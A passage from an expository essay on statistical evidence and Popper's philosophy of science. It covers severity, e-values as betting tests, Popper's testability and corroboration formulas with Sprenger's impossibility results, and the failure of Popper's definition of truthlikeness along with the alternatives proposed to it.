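A similar calculation for upper bounds shows that "less than 0.58" has passed with a severity of 0.99. So the tosses are good evidence that the coin favours heads and that the probability of heads is not much above 0.58, but poor evidence that it is above 0.55. This is more informative than "refuted at the 0.05 level". It also distinguishes the two results that had the same p-value. After 501,250 heads in a million tosses, "more than 0.50" passes with a severity of 0.99, but the severity of "more than 0.51" is practically zero.

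Popper also wanted tests to be severe, but he meant something different. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) contrasts the two ideas and explains that Mayo's severity belongs to a whole testing procedure and its error rates over imagined repetitions. That procedure includes any searching and selecting the researchers did, even if they never reported it. If an experimenter tossed 20 coins and presented the one with the most heads, the severity of "more than 0.50" would fall from 0.99 to about 0.88, the probability that 20 fair coins would all get fewer than 540 heads.

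The weak point of the method is the phrase "in a specified way". The table compares the fair coin only with coins that have some other constant probability of heads. It doesn't cover a coin whose tosses influence one another, for which the number of heads could be a very poor test. We can list the likely faults of a coin, but a theory like general relativity could be false in almost any way, including because some theory nobody has thought of is true, and it is not clear how anyone could calculate the chance that an experiment would have exposed that. Mayo answers that scientists test large theories piecemeal, through local claims whose error rates they can work out. This describes much experimental work reasonably well, but it grades only the local claims, and grading the whole theory remains a matter of judgement.

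### Testing by betting

Another way to test the coin is to bet against it. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and, before each toss, stakes a tenth of her current money on heads at even odds. If the coin lands heads, her money grows by a factor of 1.1, and if it lands tails, it shrinks by a factor of 0.9. The bet is fair if the coin is fair, since 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so on average she gains nothing. After 540 heads and 460 tails she has

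1.1^540 × 0.9^460 ≈ 20.1

dollars. The factor of 20.1 is an e-value. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define it in general as a quantity that is never negative and whose average, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1. The larger it is, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

A large e-value is unlikely if the coin is fair. The sceptic then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of finishing with $20 or more. If the chance were higher, those outcomes alone would raise her average final sum above $20 × 1/20 = $1, and the bet would not be fair. Similarly, she has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing with $100 or more.

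The factors 1.1 and 0.9 are 0.55/0.5 and 0.45/0.5. The final sum is therefore the likelihood ratio of a theory on which the probability of heads is 0.55 to one on which it is 0.5, and staking a tenth each time amounts to betting on 0.55. This also shows that Popper was too quick to call the full record of the tosses useless. All sequences are equally probable if the coin is fair but not if it favours heads, so the record becomes informative once there is a rival theory.

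### Stopping early and adding more data

The sceptic can watch her money after every toss and stop whenever she likes. Stopping only means making no more bets, and no way of timing it can turn a fair game into a profitable one. A result that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that, if the coin is fair, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays.

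Ordinary p-values have no such protection. If a researcher tests a fair coin after 500 tosses and again after 1,000, and announces a refutation when either p-value is below 0.05, the chance of a false refutation is about 8 per cent instead of 5. A researcher who checks after every toss, with no limit on the number of tosses, is practically certain to announce a false refutation eventually.

E-values from separate studies can also be multiplied. Suppose a second laboratory tosses the same coin 1,000 times, makes the same bet and gets 530 heads. Its p-value is 0.06, which is not a refutation even at Fisher's threshold. Its e-value is 2.7, so the combined e-value is 20.1 × 2.7, or about 54. The sceptic would have this much if she had bet her winnings from the first laboratory at the second. Had the second laboratory got 520 heads, its e-value would have been 0.36 and the total would have fallen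 to about 7. The product of two p-values, however, is not a valid p-value. Two p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but two studies of true hypotheses will give a product that small about 17 per cent of the time, rather than 4 per cent.

The standard methods for combining p-values require researchers to fix the number of studies without looking at the results. Chugg and colleagues describe a medical trial with 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for another 30 patients. The researchers cannot use the standard methods to combine the two p-values, or recalculate one for all 80 patients, because they would not have recruited the extra patients if the first result had been different. Even if the boss changes his mind and stops the trial at 50, the original p-value is no longer strictly valid, because it depends on what he would have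 done after other results. With e-values, the researchers can multiply the e-value for the first 50 patients by the e-value for the next 30, if they recruit them.

### Are e-values better than p-values?

Chugg and colleagues compared e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors (likelihood ratios in which each side is an average over many possible probabilities) on 21 properties that statisticians and philosophers have wanted from a measure of evidence. No measure had all of them. Bayes factors let researchers add data as they go, but do not in general limit how often researchers will refute true hypotheses. P-values do limit this, provided researchers stick to their plan. E-values do both if researchers construct them for that purpose. Among measures that can handle broad hypotheses, such as "the probability of heads is at most 0.5", e-values had the most of the desired properties.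 Chugg and colleagues warn against treating their list as a scorecard, and two of them, Ramdas and Grünwald, have done much to develop e-values.

Researchers may want a test that stays valid whenever they stop collecting data. For this purpose, Ramdas and Wang write in their book *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the only methods that no other method beats outright are those based on e-values and on their running version for data that arrive one at a time.

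Researchers may also want to choose the significance level after seeing the data, for example by reporting that a p-value of 0.012 refutes the theory "at the 0.0125 level". The usual guarantee covers only levels chosen beforehand. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, studied a weaker guarantee, under which the real rate of false refutations divided by the reported level must be at most 1 on average. He proved that this is the only guarantee that satisfies three simple axioms, one of which requires it to agree with the usual guarantee when the level is fixed. Always reporting the smallest level that the p-value permits badly violates this guarantee, because the average of 1 divided by the p-value is infinite for a true hypothesis. Researchers can meet the guarantee by reporting 1 divided by the e-value as the level, since the average e-value is at most 1 for a true hypothesis.

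Koning also found that choosing at random between two faulty procedures can produce a valid p-value. In his example, the hypothesis is true, and one procedure gives p-values below 0.01 with probability 0.02, twice as often as it should, while the other gives p-values below 0.05 with probability 0.08. A researcher who flips a fair coin to decide which to report has a valid p-value, because the errors of the two procedures cancel out. This cannot happen with e-values, because if two procedures both have averages above 1, so does any random choice between them. Whether the coin-flip result counts against p-values depends on whether one cares about the whole procedure, which has the right error rates, or about the faulty part that produced the reported number.

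E-values are usually more cautious than p-values. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, and 1/20.1 is about 0.0497, so the sceptic's bet only just refutes the theory at the 0.05 level, although the ordinary p-value was 0.012. Critics of p-values would say that the cautious figure is closer to the truth. No theory that gives the coin a constant probability of heads has a likelihood more than 24.6 times that of the fair coin, while a p-value of 0.012 may sound like odds of 80 to 1. Machete replies to this kind of criticism that significance tests were never meant to compare hypotheses, only to control errors. That is a fair defence, but it also means that a p-value is the wrong number for judging which of two theories about the coin did better.

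### The e-value depends on the bet

The most obvious objection to e-values is that they depend on how someone chose to bet. The table shows what $1 would have become after the same 540 heads.

| Bet, fixed in advance | Final sum |
|---|---|
| On 0.52 | $11.0 |
| On 0.54 | $24.6 |
| On 0.55 | $20.1 |
| On 0.60 | $0.015 |
| 50 cents on 0.55 and 50 cents on 0.45 | $10.1 |

A sceptic who suspected a bias but did not know its direction might have split her money as in the last row, and she would have had half as much evidence from the same tosses. A sceptic who bet on 0.60 would have lost nearly everything, but this would show only that 0.5 fits the tosses much better than 0.60 does, not that the coin is fair. A sceptic cannot choose 0.54 after seeing the result, because the bet would then be unfair.

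Chugg and colleagues accept the objection but reply that other measures have similar problems, since one can often compute several p-values from the same data, and a Bayes factor depends on how one averages. They also admit that statisticians agree less about what makes a good bet than about what makes a good p-value. The usual advice is to choose the bet that makes the logarithm of the money grow fastest on average if a particular rival theory is true. For a test of 0.5 against 0.55, that is the bet on 0.55.

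The bettor does not even need a rival theory that anyone believes. Chugg and colleagues discuss a test of random number generators by Ryabko and Monarev, who ran the output through ordinary file-compression software. If a coin is fair, a record of 1,000 tosses, written as ones and zeros, is very hard to compress. No compression method can shorten more than about 1 in 1,000 of all such records by ten digits or more, so a saving of ten digits is equivalent to an e-value of 2^10, or 1,024. That saving would be strong evidence that the coin is not fair, but nobody would conclude that the compression software describes how the coin behaves.

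If somebody does hold a rival theory, the dependence on the bet is much less worrying. Suppose one person says before the tosses that the probability of heads is 0.5 and another says it is 0.55. Their two theories determine the bet, and 540 heads favour the second by a factor of 20. The second theory has predicted the tosses better, although the result contradicts neither.

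## How did Popper grade theories that survive their tests?

Popper graded unrefuted theories by their testability and their corroboration. A theory's degree of testability depends on how much it forbids, so we can judge it before anyone has run a test. Its degree of corroboration depends on how much it forbids, how severe its tests have been, and how well it has stood up to them.

### Which theories are easier to refute?

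In Popper's definition, one theory is more testable than another if its potential falsifiers include all of the other's and some more besides. He could not simply count them, because any theory that has potential falsifiers has infinitely many. If a black swan on this pond contradicts a theory, so does a black swan on this pond together with rain in Vienna, or with anything else. He illustrated the definition with four hypotheses about orbits:

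- p: All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles.
- q: All planets move in circles.
- r: All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses.
- s: All planets move in ellipses.

A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so p implies the other three, and any observation that refutes one of them also refutes p. That makes p the most testable of the four and s the least. But we can't compare q and r in this way, because a planet on an elongated ellipse would refute q but not r, while a comet on an egg-shaped orbit would refute r but not q.

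Popper's second method is to count how many observations it takes to refute a theory. Suppose an astronomer plots a planet's positions on graph paper. A circle can be drawn through any three points that aren't in a straight line, so three such observations can't refute the hypothesis that the orbit is a circle of some size. A fourth can, because the new point may lie off the circle through the first three. Popper called the largest number of observations that cannot refute a theory its dimension. A theory with a lower dimension is more testable.

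| Shape of the curve | Dimension | Points needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 |
| Circle | 3 | 4 |
| Parabola | 4 | 5 |
| Ellipse | 5 | 6 |

The dimension is the number of quantities the theory leaves open. For a circle, these are the radius and the two coordinates of the centre. A related number, the VC dimension, later became important in statistical learning theory.

Dimension lets us compare theories that the first method cannot, such as a circle hypothesis and a parabola hypothesis. Popper also used it to explain part of Kepler's success. Kepler first supposed that planets move in circles. Popper thought it was no accident that this starting point led to success, though he did not suggest that Kepler chose it because it was easy to refute. The clear failure of the circle hypothesis showed that the method worked, and the circle was already a fair approximation.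 With a less testable starting point, Popper suggested, Kepler might have got no result.

It is tempting to use dimension against the rigged law, which agreed with Galileo's law at every time measured so far and then departed from it. Galileo's law with an adjustable constant, d = c × t², has dimension 1, while the family of all fifth-degree polynomials, to which the rigged law belongs, has dimension 6. But the rigged law with k = 0.5 also belongs to this family:

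d = c × [t² + 0.5 × t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)]

Only c is adjustable here, so this family also has dimension 1. Dimension ranks families of curves, and a single curve belongs to many families. Popper saw part of this difficulty. For geometrical theories such as Kepler's, he wanted to take into account whether a family stays the same when the axes move or rotate. He did not think that rotating the axes made sense for a graph of two different quantities, such as pressure and temperature. A graph of distance against time is also of this kind.

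### Crows and electrons

A highly testable theory may have failed its tests or never been tested, so Popper needed a second grade, corroboration, for how well a theory has done in tests so far. He did not think counting successes could determine this grade. People have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the electron's charge. Yet Popper judged "all crows are black" less well corroborated than the hypothesis that the charge is (4.774 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, the value the physicist Robert Millikan had found. Almost any other result would have contradicted this hypothesis, so each measurement was a severe test.

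Popper gave several rules of thumb for corroboration:

- The first few successes count for much more than later ones of the same kind.
- A success in a new field of application can raise corroboration a great deal.
- Vague predictions earn little, which is why the successes of palmists do not impress us.
- A theory loses its positive grade once a well-tested, reproducible effect has refuted it.

A degree of corroboration also needs a date, since it depends on the reports that scientists have accepted by then. Millikan's hypothesis about the electron's charge was well corroborated when Popper wrote about it, but it was false. The modern value is about 4.803, well outside Millikan's margin, because he had used too low a figure for the viscosity of air.

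Finally, the tests must be sincere attempts to refute the theory. Otherwise it would be easy to select evidence that favours it. Popper thought that no formula could express this requirement. Norton objects that the requirement wrongly makes a theory's grade depend on how the evidence was obtained. Someone who asks how good the evidence for evolution is wants to see the evidence, and it doesn't matter whether biologists obtained it through attempted refutations or by luck. Popper's requirement does guard against selective evidence, but asking for all the evidence could do the same.

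Norton adds that a successful prediction corroborates a theory only as a whole. The Duhem problem therefore applies to assigning credit as well as blame. Newton's mechanics passed tests for centuries, but his assumption of absolute rest deserved none of the credit.

### Popper's formulas

In 1934 Popper held that nobody could calculate a degree of corroboration, and that we could speak only roughly of positive and negative degrees. Twenty years later he proposed formulas. The first measures what he called the explanatory power of a hypothesis h with respect to evidence e:

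E(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) + P(e)]

Popper wrote P(e, h) for P(e | h), the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h. P(e) is the probability of the evidence without assuming the hypothesis. E is positive if the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, zero if it makes no difference, and −1 if it rules the evidence out.

Popper proposed more than one formula for degree of corroboration. The simplest is

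C(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) − P(eh) + P(e)]

where P(eh) is the probability that the evidence and the hypothesis are both true. Popper meant C to count as corroboration only when e reports the results of severe tests.

He tried the formula on a die. Let h be the hypothesis that the next throw is a six, and suppose we learn that the throw is an even number. A six is certain to be even, so P(e | h) = 1. Half of all throws are even, so P(e) = 1/2, and P(eh) is just the probability of a six, 1/6. Therefore

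C = (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/6 + 1/2) = (1/2) / (4/3) = 3/8

The table compares this with two other reports.

| Report about the throw | P(e) | Likelihood of "six" | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is even | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |
| It is greater than 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/7 |
| It is not a 2 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/10 |

The likelihood is the same in every row, although "it is not a 2" is much weaker evidence for a six than "it is greater than 4". C ranks the three reports sensibly because it also depends on how surprising each report would have been without the hypothesis.

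The die also shows why Popper refused to identify corroboration with probability. The report that the throw is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. "Not a six" remains the more probable hypothesis even though the evidence counts against it. C is 3/8 for "six" and −3/17 for "not a six", so it has the right sign in both cases. Popper's argument shows that support depends on how evidence changes a hypothesis's probability, not on how high that probability is. He also argued that scientists want theories with high content and that such theories are improbable.

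### A million tosses and a hundred

Popper also wanted his measure to give more weight to larger samples. Let h be the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and let e be the report that the share of heads in n tosses was within δ of 0.5. To find P(e), Popper treated every number of heads from 0 to n as equally probable. The report covers a range of width 2δ, so P(e) is about 2δ.

He compared a million tosses, with δ = 0.00135, and a hundred tosses, with δ = 0.135. In both cases δ is 2.7 standard deviations, so a fair coin has the same probability of landing in the range, 0.9930. The likelihoods therefore do not distinguish a very precise report from a very loose one. For the million tosses, P(e) is 0.0027, and

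E = (0.9930 − 0.0027) / (0.9930 + 0.0027) = 0.9946

which is the figure Popper printed. For the hundred tosses he printed 0.7606, but this does not follow from his own rule. P(e) should be 2 × 0.135 = 0.27, which gives

E = (0.9930 − 0.27) / (0.9930 + 0.27) = 0.57

His figure comes from using δ instead of 2δ for P(e), so he probably forgot to double it. The correction helps his case because it widens the gap between the two samples.

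We can also use E to compare the two theories about the coin that landed heads 540 times in 1,000 tosses. By Popper's rule, the probability of exactly 540 heads is 1/1,001, or about 0.0010. The theory that the probability of heads is 0.55 gives this result a probability of 0.0207 and scores 0.91. The theory that the coin is fair gives it a probability of 0.00103 and scores 0.01. When two theories are tested on the same evidence, P(e) is the same for both, so E always ranks them by likelihood and therefore leaves Galileo's law and the rigged law tied.

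The fair coin gets a positive score, even though the same result had a p-value of 0.012, because of Popper's choice of P(e). If every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, most of the probability goes to results that nobody would expect from an ordinary coin, such as 20 or 900 heads. The result of 540 heads is therefore slightly more probable if the coin is fair than it is under Popper's P(e).

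For a law without exceptions that has passed n severe tests, the same method gives a score of n/(n + 2). One success gives 0.33, ten give 0.83 and a hundred give 0.98, so the early tests raise the score most, as Popper wanted. However, the score depends only on the number of tests, so observing enough black crows would bring the score of "all crows are black" as close to 1 as we like. Here the method amounts to counting successes, which Popper had rejected. He admitted that it was very crude for non-statistical theories.

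### Does the formula reward bold theories?

Suppose again that a throw is even, and compare the hypotheses "six" and "four or six". Both predicted an even throw. "Six" forbids more, so it is the bolder and more testable hypothesis. Yet its C is lower, at 3/8 (0.375) compared with 3/7 (about 0.43) for "four or six".

Sprenger (2015) points out in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration* that whenever two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable and the evidence supports them, C is higher for the hypothesis that was more probable to begin with. Boldness raises only the maximum C that a hypothesis can reach. If someone looks at the die and sees a six, C reaches its maximum, which is 5/6 for "six" and only 2/3 for "four or six". But scientists can never verify a universal law in this way.

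Popper built this feature in so that padding a hypothesis would earn it no credit. Somebody could pad the hypothesis "six" into "six, and it is raining in Vienna". Both versions imply that the throw is even, but the throw does not test the weather. E gives both the same score, while C gives the padded one a lower score because it is less probable. But a bold hypothesis is also less probable, and the formula does not distinguish boldness from padding.

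Sprenger asked whether a better formula could avoid the problem. He wanted one because statistics textbooks give little guidance on how much support a hypothesis gains when a test fails to refute it. He examined whether any measure that depends only on P(e | h), P(e) and P(h), as Popper's does, could satisfy some modest conditions.

One condition concerns predictive success and applies to two hypotheses that cannot both be true. The first should be better corroborated if it predicts the evidence at least as well as the second and its negation predicts the evidence no better than the second's negation, provided the two are not tied in both comparisons. Another condition concerns informativeness. There should be at least one case in which the evidence supports two hypotheses and is equally probable under both, and the less probable hypothesis is corroborated at least as well as the other. (Sprenger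 considers only hypotheses with a probability of at most 1/2.) This second condition is very weak, but Sprenger's first theorem proves that no measure of this kind can satisfy both.

An example shows why. Let H1 have a probability of 0.4 and H2 a probability of 0.1, and let the remaining 0.5 belong to other hypotheses. H1 and H2 each give the evidence a probability of 0.8, and the others give it 0.2. If H1 is false, the evidence has a probability of

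(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.30

and if H2 is false, it has a probability of

(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.47

H1 and H2 predict the evidence equally well, but the negation of H1 predicts it worse than the negation of H2 does. This is because the negation of H2 includes H1, which is the more probable hypothesis and predicts the evidence well. The first condition therefore favours H1. For the same reason, a bolder hypothesis can never match a more probable one that predicts the evidence equally well.

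The second theorem replaces the condition about predictive success with two others. First, completely irrelevant evidence should not affect corroboration. If a psychologist is testing whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognise, her record of the days on which participants turned up should make no difference. Second, adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis should never raise its corroboration. Sprenger's example is the wave theory of light, which explains the interference pattern in the double-slit experiment. Adding "and the chicken came before the egg" should not make the theory better corroborated. According to the theorem, no measure can satisfy both conditions and also give a bolder hypothesis a strictly higher score than a less bold one in even one case where both predicted the evidence equally well.

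The proof shows that a measure that rewards boldness in this way must also reward padding. Suppose that H2 did score higher than H1 in the example above, where the evidence had a probability of 0.5 overall. Because irrelevant evidence makes no difference, the scores can depend only on P(h) and the ratio of P(e | h) to P(e). Replacing 0.8 and 0.5 with 1 and 0.625 keeps that ratio the same, so the scores must also stay the same. Both hypotheses now imply the evidence. But a hypothesis with a probability of 0.4 and a version padded with an irrelevant addition of probability 0.25 would have exactly these numbers, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The padded version would therefore score higher, which the second condition forbids.

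How much this damages Popper's position depends on whether he has to accept the theorems' conditions. Sprenger shows that Popper's own requirements imply the condition about predictive success only for hypotheses that are equally probable at the start, but the first theorem needs it for hypotheses that are not. Popper could therefore reject the condition in its general form. The second theorem is harder for him to avoid because both of its conditions follow from his own requirements.

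Sprenger suggests measuring corroboration by comparing a hypothesis with its best rival, rather than assuming that a single comparison with its negation is enough. He argues that if 53 per cent of tosses land heads, our judgement of the fair coin should not depend on how poorly the result fits a coin that almost always lands tails. This is also a reasonable objection in the case of the 540 heads. But under his proposal, a theory's grade will depend on which rivals people have thought of.

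### What if every law has probability zero?

Popper also held that the logical probability of a universal law is zero in an infinite universe, whatever evidence we collect. If each swan has a 99 per cent chance of being white, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 swans are all white is about 1 in 23,000, and it falls towards zero as the number of swans grows.

This causes trouble for his own formulas. P(e | h) is usually defined as P(eh) divided by P(h), which gives 0/0 if P(h) is zero. Popper knew this and constructed a version of the probability calculus in which P(e | h) still has a definite value. If a law implies the evidence, for example, the value is 1. Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, nevertheless argues that the measure is inapplicable if Popper was right about universal laws, and that his definition of testability in terms of content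 has a similar problem. Popper measured a theory's content as 1 minus its probability. If every law has probability zero, every law has a content of 1, and "all planets move in circles" has no more content than "all planets move in ellipses". When P(h) is zero, C also becomes equal to E, and the term that was supposed to penalise padding disappears.

One could save the formulas by denying that laws have probability zero. Contessa's *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* challenges two of the three assumptions behind Popper's main argument. Rowbottom's (2006) *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* replies with a narrower argument, which requires only that some laws have probability zero on any finite evidence, and gives an example from Newtonian mechanics. If Rowbottom is right, Popper's claim survives in a form that is still a problem for his measure.

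Even if the probabilities are not zero, it is unclear how anyone could find them. Rowbottom complains in *A Problem for Popper* that Popper never explained how we could know or calculate a logical probability. Popper thought logic alone could not supply the numbers. For instance, to calculate how much "all adult men are more than two feet tall" forbids, we first have to choose a scale for height, and logic does not settle that choice. For real theories he relied on comparisons. Einstein's theory of gravity explains more of the evidence than Newton's, so he gave it the higher degree of corroboration without calculating either degree. Such comparisons are probably the best use of his formulas, but they work only when it is already clear which theory explains more.

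### Why rely on the better corroborated theory?

Suppose someone has to place a net where the ball on Galileo's slope will be after 5 seconds. Galileo's law predicts 25, and the rigged law with k = 0.5 predicts 85. Popper might prefer Galileo's law because it is simpler and, in his view, more testable. But a more testable law can be wrong in more ways, so its testability alone is no reason to expect the ball at 25.

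The difficulty arises even without rigged laws. Popper described corroboration as a report on past performance. An engineer choosing between a well-corroborated theory of materials and an untested one wants to know which bridge will stand next year, and a report on the past does not settle that without an assumption linking past and future. Popper called this the pragmatic problem of induction, and Salmon pressed it against him. If a good record gives us reason to expect success, then corroboration supports the kind of inference from past to future that Popper rejected. If it doesn't, we still need to know why the engineer should prefer the well-corroborated theory.

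Conjectures and Refutations' *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes Salmon's admission that he felt he had been given "the run-around". He had asked how science could do without induction, and was told that science looks for the best explanatory theories. He then asked how to tell which theory is better, and was told that it depends on how well they stand up to severe tests. Neither answer gives a reason to act on one prediction rather than another.

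Norton argues that Popper needs induction even earlier, to decide which tests were severe. Popper wrote that a success counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the new theory we should have expected a different result. In 1919, Newtonian physics led astronomers to expect about half the shift in the stars' positions that Einstein predicted. Einstein's prediction was risky in Popper's sense only if they had good reason to expect the Newtonian value, and it is hard to see what reason they had except the past success of Newton's theory. Popper could reply that the prediction was risky simply because it was precise, and his formulas do treat risk as logical improbability. That reply avoids induction, but it brings back the question of where the logical probabilities come from.

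Popper wrote that we accept the surviving theory only tentatively, as the one most worth criticising and testing further, and that we may also call it the best-tested theory we know of. This makes good sense as a research policy, because a scientist choosing what to test next can learn a lot from a bold theory even if it fails. An engineer also learns from a failed bridge, but that failure does much more harm. On prediction for practical purposes, Popper endorsed his colleague John Watkins's reply to Salmon. Watkins denied that scientific reasoning is inductive and argued, as Salmon reports, that it can still provide a basis for rational prediction. Salmon took Popper's endorsement to show that the disagreement was real and not a misunderstanding.

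The philosopher David Miller, who had worked as Popper's assistant, gave a more radical answer. He held that nobody ever has good reasons of the kind Salmon wanted, and nobody needs them. In his view, a decision is rational when people have criticised the proposals for action and chosen one that survived. The engineer uses the well-tested theory because she conjectures that it is true and has found nothing wrong with it, while criticism has eliminated many of its rivals. Miller's position is consistent, and he is right that a demand for reasons has to stop somewhere. But no observation so far has eliminated the rigged law either. If the engineer dismisses it as arbitrary, she is relying on a judgement about which unrefuted theories deserve to be taken seriously, and Miller does not explain why that judgement should make her bridge any safer.

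Defenders of induction face a similar problem. An inductivist chooses the most probable hypothesis and a follower of Popper chooses the best corroborated one, and each has to explain why that choice is rational. *Probability and Rational Choice* (2014) argues that inductivists and falsificationists depend on almost identical claims about rational choice, so it seems that either both positions are defensible or neither is. The paper tentatively sides with the inductivist, provided that hypotheses have probabilities and one of them is the most probable.

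## How can one refuted theory be better than another?

Popper's formulas for corroboration cannot rank refuted theories. If the evidence contradicts a theory, its likelihood is zero, and both E and C equal −1, whether the theory was nearly right or wildly wrong. Popper wanted to distinguish between such theories. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes his remark that some people, including Einstein himself, sometimes want to call Einstein's theory of gravity untrue but a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

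Popper proposed ranking theories by their closeness to the truth, which he called verisimilitude. Lakatos ranked them by the new facts they had led scientists to discover.

### True and false consequences

Every theory has logical consequences, and a false theory has true ones as well as false ones. If someone believes that there are nine planets, it follows that there are more than five, which is true. In 1963 Popper called the set of a theory's true consequences its truth content and the set of its false consequences its falsity content. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

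- A has all of B's true consequences,
- A has no false consequences that B lacks, and
- A has either an extra true consequence or one fewer false one.

Popper's definition works well for true theories. There are eight planets, so "there are between seven and nine planets" and "there are zero or more planets" are both true, and the definition correctly places the first closer to the truth because it is more informative. But Popper needed the definition mainly for false theories.

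### Why the definition fails

In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof. Let A and B be false theories, and let f be any false consequence of A.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks. A then also implies "a and f", which is false because f is false. B does not imply "a and f", because it would then imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
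2. Suppose B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. B then also implies "either f is false or g is true", because it implies g. This statement is true, because f is false. A does not imply it, because A implies f, and the two together would give g. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

A would need an extra true consequence or one fewer false one to be closer to the truth than B. But any extra true consequence brings an extra false one with it, and A can't avoid a false consequence without losing a true one.

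Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster said that it would be cold, rainy and windy, and another said that it would be cold, dry and still. The first forecast seems better, since it implies the truth "it is rainy". However, it also implies the falsehood "it is cold and rainy", which the second does not. The second implies the falsehood "it is dry", but it therefore also implies the truth "it is hot or dry", which the first does not. With three features there are eight possible kinds of weather. If we count logically equivalent statements as one, each of the seven wrong forecasts that specify all three features has exactly 64 true consequences and 64 false ones.

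Popper admitted his mistake. He was tempted to compare truth contents alone, but by that measure a false theory moves closer to the truth whenever somebody adds a claim it didn't already imply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Popper also suggested that logic alone might not be able to solve the problem, and that a solution might have to refer to the questions people want a theory to answer.

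### Counting errors

Tichý proposed a simpler method, which is to judge a theory by how much the world it describes resembles the actual one, rather than by counting its consequences. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" gets one feature wrong and "cold, dry and still" gets three wrong, so the first is closer to the truth. The Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen independently had a similar idea.

Many theories leave some features open. "Cold and dry" allows both a windy day, which would give it two errors, and a still day, which would give it three. One proposal is to take the average, 2.5. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto wanted a measure that also penalised vagueness. He averaged the smallest number of errors in any case the theory allows and the total number of errors across all the cases it allows.

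| Theory | Errors in each case it allows | Average | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hot and dry | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cold and dry | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints an average of 1.3 for "hot", but the errors in the four cases add up to 4, so the average is 1.)

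On both measures, a false theory can be closer to the truth than a true one. "Hot, rainy and still" has an average distance of 1, compared with 1.5 for the empty truth "it is hot or it is not". But the measures disagree about the last two rows. "Cold, dry and still" adds an error to "cold and dry", so its average is worse, but it scores better on Niiniluoto's measure because it is more definite. One problem with averaging is that it can place a more informative truth further from the whole truth than a less informative one. "Hot or dry" averages 1.5, while the vaguer "hot, dry or windy" averages about 1.4.

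The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner complained that there seems to be no objective way to choose among such measures. We also cannot simply combine the attractive features of each approach, because Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, proved that any account combining the strictest demands of the likeness approach with those of Popper's approach is trivial in the same way as Popper's definition.

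### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Miller's more serious objection is that the number of errors depends on the vocabulary. We can call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. We can then describe all eight kinds of weather with the words "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". Today's weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

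| Forecast | Errors | Translation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The translation reverses the ranking, and there is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary. We had to define the new words in terms of the old ones, but that doesn't make them artificial. Somebody who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan", which has exactly the same form as our definition of "Minnesotan".

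Miller later extended the argument to numerical predictions. For example, suppose that the temperature is 20 degrees by day and 10 by night. Ann predicted 21 and 9, and Bob predicted 22 and 12, so Ann was closer both times. Now compare their predictions for two other quantities, from which we could work out the temperatures just as well:

| Quantity | True value | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day temperature minus night temperature | 10 | 12 | 10 |
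| Day temperature minus twice night temperature | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Bob is closer on both of these.

One reply is that some properties are more natural than others. On this view, "rainy" picks out a real division in nature and "Minnesotan" does not, and errors count only if they concern natural properties. But if we do not know which properties are natural, it is harder to estimate how close a theory is to the truth. For instance, learning that it is rainy favours "cold, rainy, windy" over "cold, dry, windy" only if "rainy" is a natural property. A defender could answer that science also provides evidence about which properties are natural, perhaps by showing which ones enter into causal relations.

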